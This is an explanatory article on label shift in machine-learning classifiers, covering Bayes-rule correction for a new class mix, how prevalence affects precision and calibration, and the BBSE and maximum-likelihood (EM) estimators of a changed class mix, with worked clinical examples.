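# Classifiers under distribution shift: what happens when the class mix in deployment differs from training

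## How a change in the class mix breaks a classifier

A classifier sorts cases into categories, called classes. For example, it might sort emails into spam and legitimate mail, or chest X-rays by whether the patient has pneumonia. In machine learning, developers build a classifier by fitting a model to examples whose classes they know, then apply it to new cases whose classes they don't. The standard theory assumes that the new cases come from the same source as the examples. Distribution shift is the general term for a failure of that assumption.

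One of the simplest causes of classifier failure is a change in how common the classes are. For example, pneumonia is rarer in August than in January. A classifier trained in August can go wrong in January, even though a sick patient's X-ray may look the same in both months, because the classifier learns how common each class is as well as what it looks like. When an X-ray is ambiguous, the output is biased towards the class that was more common in the training data, and this bias remains after the frequencies change.

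### Populations and kinds of shift

The training population p is the distribution from which the labelled examples came, and the deployment population q is the one on which people use the classifier. For a single case, x stands for the features (the pixels of the X-ray, the words of the email) and y for the class. The class mix is the share of cases in each class, p(y) in training and q(y) in deployment. With two classes, the prevalence alone describes the mix. It is the share of cases in the positive class, which by convention is the class the user is looking for.

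We can describe such a population in two equivalent ways. We can draw a class from p(y) and then draw features from p(x|y), the distribution of features within that class. Or we can draw features from p(x) and then draw the class from p(y|x), the probability of each class given those features. Kinds of shift differ in which of these distributions change and which stay fixed.

Under label shift, the class mix changes but the cases within each class look the same, so p(x|y) = q(x|y). In *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) imagine a pneumonia model trained in August on records in which 0.1% of patients have the disease. In January, the same model flags 5% of patients. This is label shift if more patients are infected but infected lungs look the same as they did before.

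Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes but the probability of each class given an input does not, so p(y|x) = q(y|x). In the opening chapter of *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (2009), edited by Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues, Amos Storkey gives the example of a model that estimates a person's risk of lung cancer over five years from recent smoking habits. A public smoking ban changes how much people smoke, but not the risk associated with a given habit. The ban will presumably also reduce the number of cancers and so change the class mix, which means that a change in class mix does not prove label shift.

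Presentation shift means that the cases within a class look different in the two populations, so p(x|y) differs from q(x|y). Spam is a common example. The textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* describes a filter that catches every kind of spam seen so far, until spammers write messages unlike any of the old ones. The chapter also describes a start-up developing a blood test for a disease of older men. Blood from healthy older men was hard to get, so the company used blood from university students instead. The sick men were easy to tell from the students because of differences in age, diet and hormones that were unrelated to the disease. The chapter calls this covariate shift. Under the definitions used here, it is presentation shift in the healthy class, and adjusting for prevalence would not have fixed the test.

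Such differences over naming are typical. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, collected the definitions in use and found that most authors require p(y|x) to stay fixed under covariate shift, while one paper defines the term by a change in p(y|x). Label shift is also called prior probability shift, target shift and change in class distribution. Moreno-Torres and colleagues call a change in p(x|y) with a constant class mix "concept shift". They set aside the case where the class mix and the appearance of the classes change together, because they considered it rarer than the others and too hard to solve at present. A hospital would face this case if it started to receive sicker patients in the same year that it replaced its scanners.

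### Causal direction

Whether p(x|y) or p(y|x) stays stable depends on how the cases arise. In *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012) assume that the mechanism turning causes into effects carries no information about how common the causes are. So if the frequency of the causes changes, there is no reason to expect the mechanism to change with it.

Many classifiers infer a cause from its effect, which Schölkopf and colleagues call anticausal prediction. In their example of handwritten digits, a writer's intention to write a 7 produces the image, so the class causes the features. People may write more sevens next year without writing them differently, so p(x|y) stays the same and label shift is the natural assumption. Diagnosis is also anticausal, since diseases cause symptoms. In causal prediction, the features cause the class, the mechanism is p(y|x),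 and covariate shift is the natural assumption. One of their examples is using a genetic sequence to predict how cells splice the messages made from it. The splicing machinery may be much the same across species whose sequences differ. The retrospective *Causality for Machine Learning* (2019) recalls that classifiers more often seemed to solve anticausal problems than causal ones, which makes label shift relevant to a large part of the field.

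The argument rests on plausibility. Schölkopf and colleagues say that they prove no theorems, and their setting has one cause, one effect and no hidden common cause. Real feature sets are more complicated. *Semi-Generative Modelling* (2018) treats the case where some features are causes of the class and others are effects of it. A pneumonia model that uses both the patient's age and the X-ray is an example. If the clinic's patients grow older, prevalence rises, but the patients with pneumonia are also older than before, so p(x|y) changes. The causal direction can also be disputed. Moreno-Torres and colleagues use card fraud as an example of features causing the class, because the user's behaviour determines whether there is fraud. One could also argue that the thief's intention causes the odd purchases, in which case the class would cause the features, as in diagnosis.

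### Why the same input needs a different answer

Bayes' rule connects the two descriptions of a population:

p(y|x) = p(x|y) p(y) / p(x)

With two classes, the odds that a case is positive given its features equal the starting odds, before the features are known, multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable those features are in a positive case than in a negative one. Label shift changes the starting odds but not the likelihood ratio, so the correct odds for the same input change too.

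A test with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity flags 90% of positives and 10% of negatives, so a flag multiplies the odds that a case is positive by nine. At 50% prevalence, a flag raises those odds from 1:1 to 9:1. At 10% prevalence, it raises them from 1:9 to 1:1, and at 1%, from 1:99 to 1:11. Precision, the share of flagged cases that are positive (called positive predictive value in medicine), therefore falls from 90% to 50% to about 8% across the three prevalences.

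| Per 1,000 people tested | 50% prevalence | 10% prevalence | 1% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positives flagged | 450 | 90 | 9 |
| Negatives flagged | 50 | 90 | 99 |
| Precision | 90% | 50% | 8.3% |
| Positives missed | 50 | 10 | 1 |
| Accuracy of the test | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Accuracy of never flagging anyone | 50% | 90% | 99% |

The test is the same in every column. At 1% prevalence, there are so many negatives that the 10% the test wrongly flags outnumber the 90% of positives it correctly flags by eleven to one. The effect reverses when a disease spreads. Lipton and colleagues point out that a cough may be weak evidence of pneumonia in normal times and much stronger evidence in an epidemic.

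### Correcting for a known class mix

If someone knows the new class mix and label shift holds, the repair takes one line of arithmetic and no retraining. Write Bayes' rule for each population, solved for the appearance of a class:

p(x|y) = p(y|x) p(x) / p(y)

q(x|y) = q(y|x) q(x) / q(y)

Label shift makes the two left-hand sides equal. Setting the right-hand sides equal and solving for the probability wanted in deployment gives

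q(y|x) = [p(x) / q(x)] × [q(y) / p(y)] × p(y|x)

The first bracket is the same for every class, so it cancels when we rescale the results to add up to one. To get the new probabilities, we multiply each class probability by its importance weight, q(y)/p(y), and divide each product by the sum of the products.

Suppose a model trained at 50% prevalence gives a patient a score of 0.80, and the clinic using it has a prevalence of 1%. The weight for the positive class is 0.01/0.50 = 0.02, and the weight for the negative class is 0.99/0.50 = 1.98. Multiplying each class's score by its weight gives 0.80 × 0.02 = 0.016 for the positive class and 0.20 × 1.98 = 0.396 for the negative class. The patient's probability of being ill is therefore 0.016/(0.016 + 0.396), or about 0.04, rather than 0.80.

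Elkan (2001) proved the two-class version in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* and pointed out why it works. It requires only the ratio of the features' likelihoods in the two classes, which can be calculated from the score and the training prevalence. There is no need to estimate each likelihood separately, which would be hopeless for an image.

The recipe leaves scores of exactly 0 and 1 unchanged, because prevalence adds no information when the features determine the class with certainty. In that case, according to *Environment and Distribution Shift*, the label-shift and covariate-shift assumptions can both be true. A change in the class mix harms predictions on ambiguous cases, so a classifier for an easy task, which has few of them, can lose very little accuracy even when the change is large.

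Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, measured how much accuracy improves when a classifier's outputs are corrected for a new class mix. They trained a small neural network on 500 artificial cases from each of two classes, then tested it on sets of 1,000 cases in which the first class made up between 10% and 90% of the total, and repeated the whole procedure ten times. Correcting the outputs with the true class mix raised accuracy from 90.1% to 94.0% when the first class made up 10% of cases, eliminating about two in five errors, and from 88.5% to 92.0% when it made up 90%. Between 40% and 60%, the gain was at most 0.2 points. The conditions were favourable because the experimenters selected the test cases by class from a single pool, so label shift held by construction, and because they supplied the true class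 mix for this comparison.

The formula works in practice only if three conditions hold. The raw score must be a fair estimate of the probability in the training population, because the formula uses it as that probability. Every class that occurs in deployment must also occur in training, or calculating its weight would involve division by zero. And someone must know q(y) or estimate it from unlabelled cases, which is a separate problem.

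### Measures that hold and measures that move

A classifier's output depends on the class only through the features. So if the distribution of features within each class stays the same, the distribution of outputs within each class does too, which Lipton and colleagues state as their first lemma. Pure label shift therefore doesn't change sensitivity or specificity at a fixed score cut-off, because each is measured within a single class. It also doesn't change the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen positive scores higher than a randomly chosen negative.

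With two classes, a change in the class mix doesn't change how cases rank by true probability. Correcting for the new mix raises or lowers every score but keeps them in the same order. With three or more classes, the order can change. If a second disease becomes common, two patients can swap places in the ranking for the first disease, because the probability of the first disease falls more for the patient whose symptoms also fit the second.

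Accuracy equals sensitivity times prevalence plus specificity times the share of negatives, so it moves towards specificity as positives become rare. In the running example it stays at 90% only because sensitivity and specificity are equal. A test with 95% sensitivity and 80% specificity would fall from 87.5% accuracy at 50% prevalence to about 80% at 1%. Even steady accuracy is little reassurance, since at 1% prevalence a rule that never flags anyone is 99% accurate. In *Severe Class Imbalance*, Drummond and Holte judge a classifier's usefulness by whether it appreciably outperforms a trivial rule, such as always choosing the majority class.

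A change in the class mix breaks calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, as well as precision. In the worked example, 80% of the cases that score 0.80 are positive in the training population, but only about 4% are positive in the clinic. The best cut-off on the raw score also changes. Moreno-Torres and colleagues illustrate this with a single feature whose values form two equal bell curves, one for each class, centred at −1.5 and 1.5. When the classes are equally common, the best dividing line is at zero. When the right-hand class grows to 80% of cases, the best line shifts left, towards the rarer class, and a classifier that keeps the old line makes avoidable errors.

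A hospital that checks an imported model by its sensitivity, specificity and area under the curve can find all three unchanged even though most of the model's alarms are now false.

### Where costs come in

The cut-off that gives the fewest errors is the right one only if all errors are equally bad. Elkan works out the general case: choose the class with the lowest expected cost. If correct decisions cost nothing, that means flagging a case whenever its probability of being positive reaches

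t = cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold t is 0.10. It can therefore be rational to act as if the less probable class were the true one. Elkan gives the example of refusing a large card payment that is most likely legitimate.

The threshold t applies to the true probability in the deployment population and does not depend on prevalence, but the corresponding raw score does. For a model trained at 50% prevalence with t at 0.10, the right cut-off on the raw score is 0.10 at 50% prevalence and about 0.92 at 1%. The patient with a raw score of 0.80 and a corrected probability of 0.04 falls below the cut-off at 1% prevalence. If a miss were 99 times as bad as a false alarm, t would be 0.01 and the same patient would be worth flagging. Prevalence and the relative harm of the two errors both affect the raw-score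 cut-off, so failing to correct for a change in the class mix has the same effect on decisions as misjudging how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm.

Practitioners often train on data with equal numbers from each class, deploy the model where positives are rare, skip the correction and report that the model works better without it. Storkey argues that they are treating the distortion as if it matched the relative importance of the two kinds of error. For a model trained at 50% positives and deployed at 1%, with a decision threshold of 0.5, this means treating a miss as 99 times as bad as a false alarm. That ratio may be about right for some emergencies, but people seldom choose it deliberately.

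### Class imbalance is a separate problem

Class imbalance and a shift in the class mix can each occur without the other, though discussions of rare classes often confuse them. If 1% of cases in deployment are positive, a training set with 1% positives is imbalanced but involves no shift, while a training set with equal numbers from each class involves a large one. *Environment and Distribution Shift* gives a many-class version of the second case, in which an image classifier is trained on 1,000 pictures of each of 1,000 categories and then deployed where some categories appear far more often than others.

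Class imbalance also poses a different problem from a shift in the class mix. The model has few examples of the rare class to learn from, and multiplying its scores by a weight cannot make up for the missing ones. Storkey describes the usual response, discarding cases from the common class, as dataset shift by design. Discarding them saves computation, and the common class is often easy to characterise with fewer cases. A model that shares parameters between classes may also otherwise use its capacity to refine predictions for common cases that were already nearly certain. Since the developer knows how many cases were discarded, the correction for a known class mix undoes the resulting shift.

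Elkan was sceptical of rebalancing as a way of handling costs. He showed that multiplying the number of negative training examples by t/(1 − t) makes a method with a threshold of 0.5 act as though its threshold were t. For t = 0.10, this means keeping one negative example in nine. But he argued that such changes have little effect on standard Bayesian methods or on how decision trees grow, and he recommended training on the data as given and applying the threshold afterwards. The exception was pruning, which removes branches from a decision tree after it has grown. When all classes but one are rare, the widely used program C4.5 often prunes the tree to a single node that assigns every case to the common class.

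### Early history

Econometricians met the problem in the 1970s through choice-based sampling, in which a survey selects people by a choice they have already made. This yields enough observations to analyse a rare choice, but the sample misstates how common that choice is. Manski and Lerman (1977), in *The Estimation of Choice Probabilities from Choice Based Samples*, treated the case in which the analyst knows the true population shares, as the later article *An efficient method of moments estimator for discrete choice models* recounts. Hosek (1979), in *An introduction to estimation with choice-based sample data*, set out the weights that restore the population's proportions. Epidemiologists had met the problem earlier in screening tests, where the count of positive results includes both ill people and false alarms, in proportions that depend on prevalence.

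The basic papers in machine learning are Elkan's, from 2001, and that of Saerens and colleagues, from 2002. Saerens and colleagues already called the correction for a known class mix a well-known formula, and concentrated on the case where the mix is unknown. In *The old EM algorithm for quantification learning*, Saerens and Decaestecker (2022) recall that the work began when they were trying to classify land cover in remote-sensing images, pixel by pixel. Storkey's 2009 chapter placed label shift in a common scheme with covariate shift and several other kinds of shift.

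The strands of research on this problem stayed separate for a long time. As late as 2018, Lipton and colleagues described learning under an unknown class mix as curiously under-explored. They learned only after submitting their paper that epidemiologists had published a forerunner of their estimator in 1966.

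## Estimating and correcting for a new class mix without labels

Correcting a classifier for a new class mix takes one line of arithmetic once the mix is known. A clinic that installs a pneumonia model gets an output for every new patient immediately, but confirmed diagnoses arrive late or not at all. Under label shift, the clinic can estimate the mix from the outputs alone, because the classifier's error rates within each class don't change. Its developers can measure those rates on labelled cases from the training population, which leaves the new class mix as the only unknown.

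### The confusion-matrix estimator

Take the test with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and suppose that it flags 26% of the patients at a new clinic. The prevalence there is not 26%, because some flags are false alarms and some ill patients go unflagged. If the prevalence is π, the flagged patients are 90% of the ill and 10% of the healthy:

0.26 = 0.90π + 0.10(1 − π) = 0.10 + 0.80π

The estimated share of patients who are ill is therefore π = (0.26 − 0.10)/0.80 = 20%. Among 1,000 patients, the test flags 180 of the 200 who are ill and 80 of the 800 who are healthy, for a total of 260, or 26%.

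The same reasoning works for any number of classes. Write ŷ for the predicted class and w(j) for the importance weight of class j, q(y=j)/p(y=j). The share of deployment cases that receive prediction i is

q(ŷ=i) = Σⱼ q(ŷ=i | y=j) q(y=j)

= Σⱼ p(ŷ=i | y=j) q(y=j)

= Σⱼ p(ŷ=i, y=j) w(j)

The first line adds up the predictions over the true classes. The second replaces the unknown error rates in deployment with those from training, which are the same under label shift. The third multiplies and divides each term by p(y=j). We get the left-hand side by counting predictions on unlabelled deployment cases, and the confusion matrix, whose entries are p(ŷ=i, y=j), from labelled training cases. There is one equation for each predicted class and one unknown weight for each true class, so we can solve the system by inverting the matrix.

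If the test's training population had 50% prevalence, the two equations are

0.45 w(ill) + 0.05 w(healthy) = 0.26

0.05 w(ill) + 0.45 w(healthy) = 0.74

The solution is w(ill) = 0.4 and w(healthy) = 1.6. Multiplying each weight by the training share of 0.5 gives a new mix of 20% ill and 80% healthy.

Lipton and colleagues called this method black box shift estimation (BBSE) because it uses only the classifier's predictions. They proved that the estimated weights converge to the true ones as the labelled and unlabelled samples grow, under three assumptions: label shift holds, every class that occurs in deployment also occurs in training, and the confusion matrix is invertible. With two classes, invertibility means that the test flags ill and healthy patients at different rates. A test that flags 30% of both groups will flag 30% of patients whatever the prevalence. Developers can check invertibility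 on their labelled data before deployment, but the other two assumptions concern the deployment population, for which they have no labels.

None of the assumptions requires a good classifier. A test with 60% sensitivity and 70% specificity would flag 36% of patients at the same clinic, and the estimate, (0.36 − 0.30)/0.30, is again 20%. The method does require correct error rates, and a classifier usually makes fewer errors on the cases it learned from than on new ones. Lipton and colleagues therefore trained the classifier on half of the labelled data and computed the confusion matrix on the other half. Using all the data for both purposes gives each step more data but introduces a small bias. If a suitable classifier already exists, all the labelled cases can be used to compute the confusion matrix.

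### How accurate the estimate is

With finite samples, both the confusion matrix and the predicted shares contain sampling error. Lipton and colleagues proved that, with high probability and enough labelled data, the squared error of the weights is at most

(constant / σ²) × (‖w‖² log n / n + k log m / m)

Here n is the number of labelled cases, m the number of unlabelled deployment cases, k the number of classes and ‖w‖² the sum of the squared true weights. The smallest singular value of the confusion matrix, σ, measures how far the matrix is from having no inverse. It is zero when the classifier cannot distinguish some of the classes at all.

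The running example has σ = 0.4, while a test with 60% sensitivity and 60% specificity has σ = 0.1, so its factor 1/σ² is sixteen times as large. In the two-class formula, the denominator shrinks from 0.80 to 0.20, which magnifies any error in the flagged share. With 1,000 patients at 20% prevalence and known error rates, the standard error of the estimated prevalence is about 1.7 percentage points for the better test and about 7.8 for the weaker one.

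The term ‖w‖² grows with the shift. If a class becomes twenty times as common, its weight is 20, and sampling errors in its column of the confusion matrix are multiplied by 20. Even with a perfect classifier, the weight of a class that was rare in training is hard to estimate because its denominator is small and uncertain. Lipton and colleagues therefore recommend collecting equal numbers of labelled cases from every class when the developer can choose which cases to label and knows nothing about the future mix. This deliberately creates a shift, but one the estimator can handle well.

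The bound also suggests choosing the classifier with the largest σ, which requires only labelled training data. In an experiment by Lipton and colleagues on images of handwritten digits, σ was larger after five passes of training than after one, and the network trained for longer was also better at detecting a change in the class mix.

### Negative weights and regularisation

Inverting the matrix can give impossible estimates. If the 90% test flags 8% of a sample, the estimated prevalence is (0.08 − 0.10)/0.80 = −2.5%. Chance alone can cause this when a class is rare. At a true prevalence of 1%, the test flags 10.8% of patients on average, but in about three out of ten samples of 200 patients it flags fewer than 10%, which makes the estimate negative.

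A negative weight is dangerous if the developer retrains the classifier with it. Training normally reduces the error on each example, but a negative weight makes training increase the error on that class, and the error can grow without limit. Lipton and colleagues prevent this by clipping negative weights to zero, which treats the class as if it no longer occurs. A classifier rescaled with a weight of zero would never diagnose the disease again, so clipping suits an unimportant class better than a rare and dangerous one.

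If a classifier never predicts a rare class, the confusion matrix has an empty row and cannot be inverted. Lipton and colleagues suggest averaging the classifier's probabilities instead of counting its predicted labels, because the classifier can give a class a higher probability on its own members than on other cases even if it never ranks that class first. Another option is to merge the classes that the classifier confuses and estimate their combined share. If σ falls below a chosen minimum, Lipton and colleagues' algorithm keeps all the weights at 1, which leaves the classifier unchanged.

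In 2019, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues proposed a less abrupt safeguard, regularised learning under label shift (RLLS). *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (Garg, Wu and colleagues, 2020) describes it as a constrained version of the same calculation with a penalty on the distance of the weights from 1. Since a weight of 1 means no change, the penalty pulls noisy estimates back towards the training mix. It also tends to make the method underestimate shifts that are real and large, and the user must choose how strong to make it.

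### The maximum-likelihood estimator

A predicted label discards much of what a classifier has computed. A patient with a score of 0.51 and a patient with a score of 0.99 both count as one flag. The maximum-likelihood estimator (MLLS) uses the scores themselves. Saerens and colleagues introduced it in their 2002 paper as an iterative procedure:

1. Take the training mix as the first guess at the deployment mix.
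2. Correct each deployment case's class probabilities with the formula for a known class mix, as if the guess were the true mix.
3. Average the corrected probabilities over all deployment cases. The averages are the new guess.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the guess stops changing.

In the running example, half of the training population is ill. In that population, a flagged patient has a 0.90 probability of being ill, and an unflagged patient has a 0.10 probability. At the clinic, 26% of patients are flagged.

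| Pass | Prevalence assumed | Probability if flagged | Probability if unflagged | New average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.90 | 0.10 | 30.8% |
| 2 | 30.8% | 0.80 | 0.05 | 24.3% |
| 3 | 24.3% | 0.74 | 0.03 | 21.9% |
| 4 | 21.9% | 0.72 | 0.03 | 20.8% |
| Limit | 20% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 20% |

The first average is too high because the uncorrected probabilities still reflect a population in which half the patients were ill. Each pass removes part of that bias. The procedure is an instance of expectation-maximisation (EM), a general method for fitting a model when a quantity, here each patient's true class, is unobserved.

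The limit is the class mix that makes the observed deployment cases most probable. Under label shift, a candidate mix q gives a case x the probability density Σᵢ p(x|i) q(i). By Bayes' rule this equals p(x) Σᵢ [p(i|x)/p(i)] q(i). The factor p(x) doesn't depend on the candidate, so we can ignore it, and no one has to model the distribution of X-ray images. What remains to maximise is

Σₓ log Σᵢ [p(i|x) / p(i)] q(i)

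where the outer sum runs over the deployment cases. Only the classifier's probabilities and the training mix appear in it.

Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2020), in *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation*, proved that this function is concave, so it has no separate local peaks where a search could get stuck. The logarithm of a weighted sum of the unknown shares is concave, and so is a sum of such logarithms. Requiring the shares to be non-negative and add up to one does not create extra peaks. EM therefore reaches the best possible value, as would any standard method for concave problems. Its estimates cannot be negative because they are averages of probabilities. The time for each pass grows with the number of cases and classes but does not depend on image size.

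### Why the likelihood method needs calibration

The formula treats each score as the true probability of the class in the training population. Neural networks' scores are often too extreme. Garg and colleagues constructed an example in which the resulting error can be calculated exactly.

Class 0 has a single feature that follows a bell curve centred at μ, and class 1 has one centred at −μ, both with standard deviation 1. The classes are equally common in training. In deployment, class 0 makes up a share α. The classifier looks only at the sign of the feature. When it is positive, the classifier gives class 0 a probability of c, and when it is negative, it gives class 1 a probability of c. The classifier is calibrated if c equals s, the true share of class 0 with a positive feature. With unlimited deployment data, the error in the estimated share of class 0 is

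|(1 − 2α)(s − c) / (1 − 2c)|

and the errors in the two importance weights add up to four times as much.

When μ = 1, s is about 0.84. If class 0 makes up 20% of deployment cases, an overconfident classifier with c = 0.95 leads to an estimate of 27%, and an underconfident one with c = 0.75 leads to an estimate of 9%. Collecting more unlabelled cases doesn't help, because the error comes from the scores. The error is zero when α is 50%, so in this example a developer who checked the method on data with the original mix wouldn't detect it. BBSE would avoid the error because it takes s from the labelled data and doesn't use c.

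Garg and colleagues proved that MLLS converges to the true mix if the classifier's confusion matrix, computed from its probabilities, is invertible and the classifier is canonically calibrated. Canonical calibration is a strict form of calibration in which, among cases that receive the same full list of class probabilities, each class occurs as often as its stated probability. Calibration alone is not enough. As Lecestre (2026) points out in *Non-asymptotic analysis of label shift quantification*, a classifier that outputs the training mix for every case is perfectly calibrated, but its outputs carry no information about a new mix.

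Checking calibration separately for each class is also not enough to ensure that MLLS recovers the true mix. Garg and colleagues give an example with three classes and six equally common inputs. For one input, the classifier gives probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 when the true ones are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.7. For another, it gives 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2 when the true ones are 0, 0.8 and 0.2. Across the inputs where the classifier gives the first class a probability of 0.1, that class occurs 10% of the time on average, and the same is true for every other class and predicted probability. Yet when the true deployment mix is 80%, 10% and 10%, MLLS converges to about 84%, 8% and 8%.

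### Bias-corrected temperature scaling

Developers usually repair calibration after training, using labelled cases they set aside. The most popular method for neural networks is temperature scaling, which divides the network's raw class scores by a single number T before turning them into probabilities. A T above 1 makes all the probabilities less extreme.

Temperature scaling adjusts every class with a single number, so it cannot correct an error that affects some classes more than others. Alexandari and colleagues found that after temperature scaling, the average probability for a class often still differed from the share of cases in that class, even with no shift. This error is especially harmful to MLLS, which estimates the new mix from the predicted probabilities for each class. If a network always overstates one class, MLLS can wrongly estimate that the class has become more common.

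They therefore added a constant for each class, which they called bias-corrected temperature scaling. If f(j) is the original probability for class j, the new one is proportional to

exp(log f(j)/T + b(j))

The developer chooses T and the constants b(j) to make the correct labels of the held-out cases as probable as possible. With ten classes, this means fitting eleven numbers, which takes far fewer labelled cases than training the network did. On a standard set of small photographs, this method and a more flexible one with a separate scale for each class left much less systematic bias than temperature scaling did.

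Alexandari and colleagues also changed the value that the EM procedure uses for the training mix. They averaged the calibrated probabilities over the held-out labelled cases instead of counting the labels. Suppose that 10% of training cases are positive, the classifier's probabilities average 12%, and there has been no shift. If the procedure starts from 10%, the first pass gives 12%, which wrongly indicates a shift. If it starts from 12%, the estimate stays there. They proved that averaging the probabilities is the only choice that leaves the estimate unchanged when there is no shift. Counting the labels gave poor results, sometimes worse than no correction, when the calibration method had no class constants.

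### What the two estimators have in common

BBSE solves a set of equations and MLLS climbs a likelihood, but Garg and colleagues showed that they are versions of one method. Choose any summary z of a case that depends only on its features. Under label shift, the distribution of z within each class is the same in both populations. The true weights therefore satisfy

Σⱼ p(z, y=j) w(j) = q(z)

for every value of z. An estimator looks for weights that make the reweighted training distribution on the left match the deployment distribution on the right. In BBSE, z is the predicted label, and the match is exact because there are as many equations as unknowns. In MLLS, z is the full list of probabilities. It can take too many values for an exact match, so the method minimises a standard measure of the difference between the two distributions, the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

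Building a confusion matrix is one way to calibrate a classifier. For each predicted label, the matrix shows how often each true class occurs, and these frequencies are calibrated probabilities. In the running example, they are 0.90 and 0.10, which is why EM gave the same 20% as the linear equation. The calibration is correct but coarse, since every flagged patient receives the same probability.

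Garg and colleagues tested whether this coarseness explains why MLLS is usually more accurate. When they gave MLLS the probabilities from the confusion matrix, it performed about as well as BBSE, so ordinary MLLS's advantage did not come from using likelihood. In a simulation with known probabilities, they grouped the scores into bins and replaced each score with the average for its bin. The error fell as the number of bins rose. With real data, the number of bins is limited because each one needs enough labelled cases to estimate its probability.

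The choice between the estimators depends on how well the developer can calibrate the classifier. Garg and colleagues split the error of MLLS into two parts: sampling error, which shrinks in proportion to 1/√m as the number of deployment cases m grows, and error from miscalibration, which more cases do not reduce. When its assumptions hold, BBSE has no error that persists in this way, but it needs more data for the same precision. If a test returns only yes or no, the choice makes little difference, because MLLS then takes its probabilities from the confusion matrix, as in the running example, and has no finer information to use.

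### Rescaling the outputs or retraining the classifier

Once the weights are known, there are two ways to apply them. The quick way is to rescale the outputs with the formula for a known class mix. With the clinic's weights of 0.4 and 1.6, a score of 0.80 becomes a probability of 0.50.

The other way is to retrain the classifier on the original labelled data, multiplying the error on each example by the weight of its class. An error on a healthy patient would then count four times as much as an error on an ill one. Lipton and colleagues used this method, which does not require the original scores to be calibrated. If the model is too simple to fit every class well, the weighting also makes it fit the classes that are common in deployment more closely.

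Retraining has practical drawbacks. A hospital that bought its model rarely has the training data, and it would have to retrain every time the mix changed. Very large weights also make the retrained classifier depend on a few examples. Lipton and colleagues acknowledge that an unweighted classifier, though biased, can sometimes be better than a weighted one that varies greatly from sample to sample.

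Alexandari et al. and Garg et al. also cite Byrd and Lipton's 2019 finding that weighting training examples affects deep neural networks less than expected. A large network can fit nearly all of its training examples whatever their weights, so the weights change little. For such networks, rescaling calibrated outputs takes less computation and has a clearer justification. The last pass of EM also computes the corrected probability for every deployment case, so the correction needs no separate step.

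### Detecting a shift

Correcting a classifier when the class mix has not changed adds noise and can make the classifier worse. Lipton and colleagues suggest testing for a shift first and correcting only if the test finds one. Under the three assumptions of BBSE, the class mix has changed if and only if the distribution of predicted labels has changed. The developer can therefore test for a shift by comparing the classifier's outputs on training and deployment data with any standard two-sample test.

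Comparing the images directly can also detect a shift, but tests for a difference between samples lose power rapidly as the number of features grows. The classifier reduces each image to a single output that is sensitive to the class. Lipton and colleagues tested this approach on handwritten digits, with 20,000 images in each of the training, validation and test sets. They removed a share of the fives from the training and validation sets, then compared the classifier's outputs on the validation and test sets. With no images removed, the test raised false alarms at the intended rate. With half of the fives removed, it detected the shift more often than a leading test that compared the images directly.

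A positive result shows that the population has changed, but not how. If a test for a disease flags 26% of patients where it used to flag 50%, the disease may be rarer or the test may be missing more cases. Lipton and colleagues describe a further check, which weights the labelled training cases by the estimated importance weights and compares the distribution of their features with that of the deployment cases. If label shift holds, the two should differ only by sampling error, so a large difference is evidence against it. The comparison must use more than the predicted labels, because BBSE sets the weights to make those match.

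Frequent testing increases the number of false alarms. A hospital that tests every week at the usual 5% level should expect two or three a year. With very large samples, the test detects changes too small to affect any decision, so it is more useful to look at the size of the estimated change.

### A class mix that keeps changing

The estimators above assume that the new class mix stays fixed, but the prevalence of an infection can change every week. Lipton and colleagues propose applying BBSE to a trailing window of cases. They note that a longer window contains more cases but makes the estimate less up to date.

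Suppose the clinic sees 100 patients a day and prevalence is around 20%. With the 90% test, one day's patients give an estimate with a standard error of about 5.5 points. Averaging over seven days reduces the standard error to 2.1 points, and over 28 days to 1.0. But if prevalence is rising by half a point a day, the seven-day average lags today's value by 1.5 points and the 28-day average by nearly 7. A week is a sensible window here, but it should be shorter in a fast epidemic and longer in a stable period. The right length depends on how fast the mix is changing, which the clinic is also trying to estimate.

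MLLS has the same trade-off, and it has a further problem if each week's calculation starts from the previous week's result. Every pass multiplies the current share of each class, so a share that has fallen to exactly zero stays at zero, even if the class reappears. Starting each week from the training mix avoids this.

Tracking also relies on an old confusion matrix or calibration. Each new window adds predictions but no labels, so the assumption that patients within each class look the same has to hold for longer and longer.

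### Contaminated data

Deployment data may contain cases that belong to none of the classes, such as patients with a new disease or images from a faulty scanner. Suppose 2% of the clinic's cases are like this and the test flags them all. It then flags 27.5% of cases instead of 26%, and BBSE gives a prevalence of 21.9%, although the true figure among ordinary patients is 20%.

Lecestre studied how much such cases can affect MLLS. A fraction λ of the n deployment cases may come from any distribution at all, and the goal is the class mix among the rest. If the classifier's probabilities are otherwise correct, the squared error of the estimated mix is, with high probability, at most a constant times

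λ + k log(n/k) / n

plus a small term that depends on the confidence level. The second part is ordinary sampling error. The damage from contamination therefore has a limit that depends on how many foreign cases there are and not on what they look like. Lecestre notes that the earlier guarantees, by Dussap and colleagues in 2023 for a different family of estimators, covered only one type of contamination.

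The bound is on the squared error, so the error itself can grow with the square root of λ. With two classes and 10,000 cases, the sampling term is about 0.002, so contamination of 1% already dominates it. One of the numerical constants in the proof is 2.1 million, so the bound describes how the error grows but cannot give a clinic a usable margin of error.

Lecestre presents the result as theoretical support for a 2002 remark by Saerens and colleagues that EM was more robust than the confusion-matrix method in their simulations. The proof shows that MLLS is robust in the sense above, but not that BBSE is less robust, because it contains no corresponding lower bound on BBSE's error.

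### Confidence regions for the importance weights

A single estimate of the weights doesn't show how wrong it might be, and any error carries into every corrected probability. *From Matrix Inversion to Constraints* (Li, Han and Ma, 2026) develops confidence regions for the weights that are valid at any sample size, assuming label shift.

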